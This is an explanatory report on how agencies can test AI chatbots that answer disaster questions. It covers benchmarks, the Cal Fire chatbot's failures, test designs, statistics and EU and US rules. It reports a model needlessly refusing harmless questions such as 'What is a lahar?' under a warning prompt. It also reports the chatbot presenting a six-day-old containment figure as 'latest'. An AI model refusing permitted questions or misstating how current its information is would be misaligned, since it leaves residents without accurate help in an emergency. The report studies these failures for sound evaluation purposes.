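An agency can find many of these failures by asking a system the same questions under good and bad conditions and comparing the answers. Published disaster benchmarks cover only a small part of this testing. They measure how well a model uses the right document when it has one, but not whether it detects that the document is missing or out of date.

### What disaster benchmarks measure

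*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 3,000 questions about eight types of disaster. Of these, 2,000 are multiple-choice questions with four options, and 1,000 need a written answer. A language model drafted the questions from passages in DisastIR, the collection that Yin and colleagues had built to compare search models. Five researchers with backgrounds in disaster work then revised the questions. Each model answered without documents, with the passage that contains the answer, and with that passage shuffled among four distracting ones.

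| Model | Measure | No documents | Right passage and four distractors | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Correct option | 93.14% | 96.70% | 99.65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Correct option | 92.19% | 95.35% | 96.70% |
| Qwen3 8B | Correct option | 88.65% | 96.25% | 99.65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Key facts included | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Key facts included | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
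| Gemma 7B | Key facts included | 72.9% | 69.7% | 89.7% |

Adding the distractors lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only three percentage points, but its errors rose from 7 to 66 in 2,000 questions. Gemini 3 Pro made more errors with distractors, 93, although Chen and colleagues describe it as the most robust to them because its accuracy fell the least. Its accuracy fell so little partly because it had already made 66 errors with the right passage alone. An agency should therefore compare how many errors systems make in poor conditions, as well as how far their scores drop.

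To score the written answers, experts split 200 reference answers into key facts, about four per answer, and checked which of them each model had included. Gemma 7B and, by half a point, Gemini 1.5 Pro included fewer key facts with the distractors than with no documents. The other 18 models did better with documents. The score has a serious gap for emergency use because it doesn't penalize false statements, so an answer with every key fact and an invented road closure would get full marks.

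*DisastQA* does not test whether a model declines to answer when the documents lack the information. Any documents the model receives always include the right passage, and none of the four options is that the answer is missing. The questions also differ from those residents ask during a flood. GPT-5.2 answered 93% of the benchmark's questions from memory, so most concern lasting knowledge or published reports, not events of the same day.

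The highest scores may also be slightly inflated. People who answered a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions agreed with the answer key 95.4% of the time, less often than GPT-5.2 did when given the right passage. One possible reason is that a language model drafted the options, which could make the correct one easier for other models to recognise.

*DisasterQA* (Rawat, 2024), an older benchmark, tested five models of the time on 707 multiple-choice questions collected from online quizzes, videos and study documents. Its accuracy figure hides refusals because it leaves out any question the model did not answer. The figure is therefore one minus the selective risk, and it means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions answered.

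One of Rawat's prompts warned the model that people might die if it answered wrongly. Gemini 1.5 Flash then left 73 questions unanswered and scored 81.2% on the rest, its highest first-attempt accuracy with any prompt. It got only about 73% of all 707 questions right. Some refusals had no benefit, such as when a safety filter blocked "What is a lahar?", although a lahar is just a volcanic mudflow. An agency that writes a stern warning into its own prompt could make its system refuse too often in the same way, and a score that ignores refusals would make the change look like an improvement.

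### What a small staff test missed at Cal Fire

Cal Fire launched a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE on its website in May 2025. Governor Newsom's office promised quick, reliable answers and "near-real-time emergency information" in its launch statement, *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). CBS News reported in *Cal Fire debuts a new AI tool for Californians seeking wildfire information* that the chatbot does not connect users to staff, so anyone it cannot help has to look elsewhere.

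The best account of how Cal Fire's chatbot performed is The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*, based on tests by the news organisation CalMatters. Before launch, a team of about four people at Cal Fire tested the chatbot with questions they expected from the public. CalMatters then asked its own questions in May and June.

| Subject of the question | Reply | What was wrong |
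|---|---|---|
| Containment of the Ranch Fire | 50%, from the "latest" update of 10 June | The figure was six days old, and containment had reached 85% |
| What to put in an "evacuation kit" | A list of items | Nothing |
| What to put in a "go bag" or similar | A link, sometimes with "I'm not sure" | The linked website had the list |
| Evacuation orders for a fire | No information | The chatbot could not provide it |
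| Job openings at the agency | None | The state's job site showed two |

CalMatters reported that the chatbot gave no incorrect answers to its questions. CalMatters seems to have meant that the chatbot invented nothing, because the reply about jobs was false when the chatbot gave it. The containment figure was real, but the word "latest" made it misleading. A test that checks only whether each answer matches a document would pass both replies.

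Staff could have found these faults with little effort. Asking about a fire whose containment had just changed would have exposed the old figure, and four wordings of one question exposed the problem with the supply list. Translation would have been harder to check. A team of four probably could not have judged replies in 70 languages, and the Japanese and English results from Itai and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals can change with the language.

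Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to answer questions about evacuations. Sanchez asked the public to be patient while staff read users' questions and corrected the replies. For a fire without evacuation orders, Sanchez wanted the chatbot to reply that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident". Like any "no" based on an empty search, this reply is safe only if the chatbot searches a complete and current list of orders.

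Correcting replies after launch improves a service. For example, CalMatters found that the chatbot had no answer to "What can you help me with?" in early May but had one by mid-June. But this method relies on residents to test the system. It also makes the corrected questions less useful as tests, because a reply that staff have fixed by hand shows little about how the system handles a question nobody has checked.

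Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told CalMatters that an agency should set performance criteria before it chooses a vendor, ideally with benchmarks from an independent third party. Mila Gascó-Hernandez of the University at Albany recommended collecting the questions the public is likely to ask and having members of the public try the system before launch.

R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that the agency did not need a chatbot, and that automatic data feeds and a page of approved answers would have prevented the failures. The opinion piece appears to rely on the CalMatters findings rather than new evidence, but its argument is persuasive for simple facts. Cal Fire's home page (2026) lists the containment of active fires in a table, and looking up a figure there doesn't require a language model. A pre-release test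 should therefore require the chatbot to do better than the simplest alternative, such as a table or a list of approved answers.

Cal Fire has since offered evacuation information in a separate app, AwareCA, which it began advertising in October, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cal Fire has a new app* (2026). The article reports that the app shows evacuation orders from official sources for all fires over 10 acres, and that local fire and police departments can post updates directly. In an undated Instagram post, Cal Fire still offers the chatbot for preparedness advice and active incidents, but tells people to follow their county sheriff and local agencies for evacuation orders. Telling users about this limit is better than leaving them to discover it. Neither the article nor the post includes results from a new test, so it is unclear whether the chatbot still returns old containment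 figures.

### One question, five sets of documents

A more systematic test keeps the question the same and changes the documents, as GRAB-RAG does with general-knowledge questions. Suppose a resident asks at 17:00, "Can I take my dog to the school shelter?" The bulletins below are invented.

| State of the documents | What the device holds | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | County, 14:10: the school is open and dogs on leads may enter | Yes, on a lead, with the source and time |
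| Missing | No document that mentions the school | No bulletin on this was found, with the shelter line's number |
| Partial | County, 14:10: the school is open | The school is open, but the bulletin does not mention dogs |
| Outdated | County, the day before: the school is open and dogs on leads may enter | The old statement with its date, and a note that the device has nothing newer |
| Conflicting | County, 14:10: dogs may enter. Shelter operator, 14:30: no dogs | Both statements with their sources and times |

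Testers should write the correct response for every state before they run the system, because a fluent reply is easy to excuse afterwards. They should also replace any text they remove with a related bulletin of similar length. Otherwise the system may react to the shorter text rather than the missing fact. Kamath and colleagues' checking model, for example, relied partly on passage length.

The outdated state needs a second version in which the collection holds both the old bulletin and its replacement. The system should then answer from the replacement without presenting the two as a conflict. A system could pass the first version by always showing the time of its source, but fail the second by picking the older bulletin.

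Testers should then combine each state with three wordings and four hardware levels. The wordings could be a plain question, an everyday version ("Do they take pets at the school?") and a garbled or incomplete one ("dog ok at shelter"). The hardware levels could be the four services in the earlier fallback chain: a large model on a server, a small model on the phone, plain search and stored answers. This gives 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 combinations, or cells.

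The correct response can differ between test conditions. Plain search cannot answer "yes", so it should return the right passage with its timestamp. If the town has two shelters and the question doesn't specify one, the system should ask which is meant or give an answer for each. Testers should also cut the network while the system is writing a reply.

With 300 questions in every cell, the test produces 18,000 replies, which would take 150 hours to mark at 30 seconds each. A language model can sort the replies first, but the one that classified responses in AbstentionBench matched human judgments only 88% of the time, which is far too imprecise to confirm an error rate of 1%. Staff would need to mark every reply that the model flags and a random sample of those it accepts. An agency with less time could run fewer cells, keeping those that combine outdated or missing documents with the hardware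 that will be available in a disaster.

### What to record in each cell

For each cell, testers should record the number of wrong answers, the severity of each error, the amount of over-abstention and the delay. Over-abstention cannot occur when the documents are missing, because declining is then the correct response. When the documents are partial, refusing the whole question counts as over-abstention because the system could have answered the part the documents cover.

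The agency should set the severity scale before testing. It can reuse the harm values from its abstention rule. For example, an unnecessary drive for sandbags might count as 1 and a false cancellation of a tsunami warning as 100. The scale should also include partial answers that hide a gap. When measuring delay, the slowest replies matter more than the average, and any reply that arrives after the agency's time limit should count as a failure.

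The next table gives invented results for the phone model with plain wording and 300 questions in each cell.

| State of the documents | Wrong answers | Over-abstentions | Serious errors | 95% of replies arrived within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 (2%) | 15 | 0 | 24 s |
| Missing | 24 (8%) | – | 4 | 21 s |
| Partial | 36 (12%) | 30 | 5 | 25 s |
| Outdated | 90 (30%) | 12 | 31 | 24 s |
| Conflicting | 54 (18%) | 27 | 12 | 29 s |

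The overall error rate depends on how often the documents are in each state. In a quiet week, they might be complete for 80% of questions and missing, partial, outdated or conflicting for 5% each, and the system would answer 5% of questions wrongly. During a fast-moving fire, the shares might be 30% complete, 10% missing, 10% partial, 30% outdated and 20% conflicting, and the same system would answer about 15% wrongly. Vendors who quote a single accuracy figure are assuming a particular mix of states and often don't report it.

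Staff can also use the table to decide what to fix. Outdated documents cause 31 of the 52 serious errors, so a better rule for replacing old bulletins would probably help more than a better language model.

Asking the same questions in every cell makes comparisons more sensitive. Suppose the server model gets 24 of 300 questions wrong and the phone model gets 36 wrong. If they had answered different questions, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Because they answered the same ones, testers can look at just the questions where only one model was right. If the phone model failed on 20 that the server model got right, and the reverse happened on 8, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Developers can also check whether the 20 failures share a cause.

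### How many questions are enough

A test without failures does not prove that a system never fails. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent questions is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Questions asked without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 questions |
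|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

If a few staff members each try 25 questions and find no fault, they have shown only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. With 300 questions and no failures, that limit falls to 1.0%, but a single failure raises it to about 1.6%. Developers cannot restore the lower limit by fixing that failure and repeating the same 300 questions, because they have now tuned the system to them. They need new questions, and the agency should keep a reserve set that the vendor has never seen.

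The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose the 300 questions are really 30 questions in ten wordings each. If ρ is the correlation between results for wordings of the same question, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions, where m is the number of wordings. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 replies are worth about 55 questions, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. Questions about the same bulletin are linked in a similar way. Rewording is still useful, as the Cal Fire supply list shows, but it can't replace new questions and new documents.

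Rare and dangerous errors need to be counted separately. In the earlier tsunami example, the system should answer "cancelled" only if the chance that the warning is still in force is below 1%. To show that its "cancelled" answers meet this limit, the agency would need to see 299 of them without a mistake. Correct answers to other questions would not count. For such errors, it may be better not to let the model decide. If the software shows a cancellation only when one arrives through the issuing office's own channel, testers can check that rule directly with forged, delayed and missing messages.

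Even a large sample covers only the conditions it came from. The agency can get some idea of how the system would handle a new disaster by building it without any of the documents or questions from one past disaster, then testing it on those. Repeating this for several disasters gives a range of error rates, and the highest is a more cautious guide to the next event than the average.

### Silent trials and exercises

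A test written in an office covers only the problems its writers thought of. In a silent trial, the system receives the same questions as call-takers during a real incident, but nobody acts on its replies. Staff later compare its replies with the call-takers' answers. Hospitals use the same method to test medical AI before doctors rely on it.

Silent trials use live document feeds, so they can expose faults such as the old containment figure at Cal Fire. A test with a prepared folder of bulletins would probably miss that fault, because the folder would already contain every bulletin. Silent trials also collect real questions, with the missing details, spelling mistakes and mixed problems that staff tend to leave out when they write test questions.

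The call-taker's reply can be wrong. The Los Angeles Times reports that during a fire in Orange County, a regional captain for Watch Duty, a fire information app that relies partly on people monitoring radio traffic, mistakenly said an evacuation order had been lifted before it had. The example comes from the head of the company that makes AwareCA, and Watch Duty quickly corrected the error. Los Angeles County also sent erroneous evacuation alerts during the 2025 fires. Reviewers should therefore compare both the call-taker's reply and the system's answer with a record of what was true at the time, which also gives them a human error rate to judge the system against.

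Suppose the system and the call-takers disagree on 40 of 400 questions, and the review finds that the system was wrong in 30 and the call-taker in 10. Reviewers still need to check some of the 360 agreements, because the system and the call-takers may have relied on the same outdated bulletin. Because all 400 questions come from one incident, the trial may have to continue through several incidents before the results are a good guide to the system's performance in the next one. This could take years where disasters are rare.

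A silent trial cannot show what people do with an answer, so an agency also needs exercises with residents. Organisers could give them phones that run the system, cut the network partway through, and close a shelter but update only half of the phones. They would then record where each person decided to go, how long the decision took, and whether the person noticed the time on the bulletin. The participants should include older people, people who read the bulletins in a second language and people who rarely use a smartphone.

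People in an exercise know they are safe and may read more carefully than they would in a flood, so they probably make fewer mistakes. Even so, an exercise is likely to be the closest an agency can get, before release, to direct evidence of how people will behave.

After these tests, the agency can release the system in stages. Call-takers might use it first, with the source passage beside each answer. The public could then use it for low-risk subjects such as sandbags. Questions about evacuation routes would come last. Before each stage, the agency should decide what would make it switch the system off, such as a single false cancellation. It should repeat the core tests after every change to the model, the prompt or the search index, because a change can alter many answers without lowering accuracy, as happened with Khan and T's 6-bit copy.

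### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients (European Union, 2024). Point 5(d) does not include providing information to the public.

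The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of how it reads the entry.

| System | Covered by point 5(d)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns urgency to emergency calls and routes responders | Yes | It classifies calls and sets priorities |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge how severe it is | Yes | It helps to classify the call |
| Chats with people in a mental health crisis and assesses urgency | Yes | It performs a first triage |
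| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | No | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Forecasts floods or the spread of wildfires | No | It has no link to dispatching |
| Shows responders where casualties are | Yes, but exempt | It only organises existing facts |

A system that only answers questions such as "Is the shelter open?" from public bulletins therefore probably falls outside the entry. This is an inference, because none of the European Commission's examples describes such a system. The interpretation could also change. The Commission published its guidelines on high-risk systems as drafts on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The Commission also notes that its examples are not exhaustive and it may update them.

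Small additions could bring an information system within the entry. A chatbot that only forwards unanswered questions to staff in the order they arrive would start to resemble the crisis chatbot that the Commission counts as high-risk if it moved messages such as "water is coming into the house" to the top of the queue. An agency may well want this feature, since sorting by urgency could save lives, but it should then expect to meet the stricter duties. These include testing before release against measures and probability thresholds that the provider has set in advance, which is close to the test plan described above.

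The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the starting dates, and the high-risk requirements now apply to uses in this list from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

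Some rules still apply to systems outside the high-risk list. A chatbot should tell people that they are not communicating with a human (European Commission, 2025). This rule applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date (EdLaw, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). It does not require the chatbot to show how old its information is or to recognise an unanswerable question, so a chatbot could comply with the Act and still have every fault that CalMatters found.

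In the United States, the main general guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Several of its recommendations apply to the failures described here, including documenting the limits of what a system knows, testing it under conditions similar to those in which it will be used, and showing that it can fail safely when it goes beyond its limits. The framework does not set an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of test questions.

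Guidance for the emergency sector is also general. In *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) advises that emergency services will need to review some of their practices to comply with the Act. The document focuses on emergency call centres, where AI use is growing quickly, rather than on public chatbots. An agency that buys an information system therefore has to write its own limits into the contract. For example, the contract could allow at most 1% wrong answers when documents are outdated, no false cancellations in 300 attempts, and at most 10% over-abstention when documents are complete.
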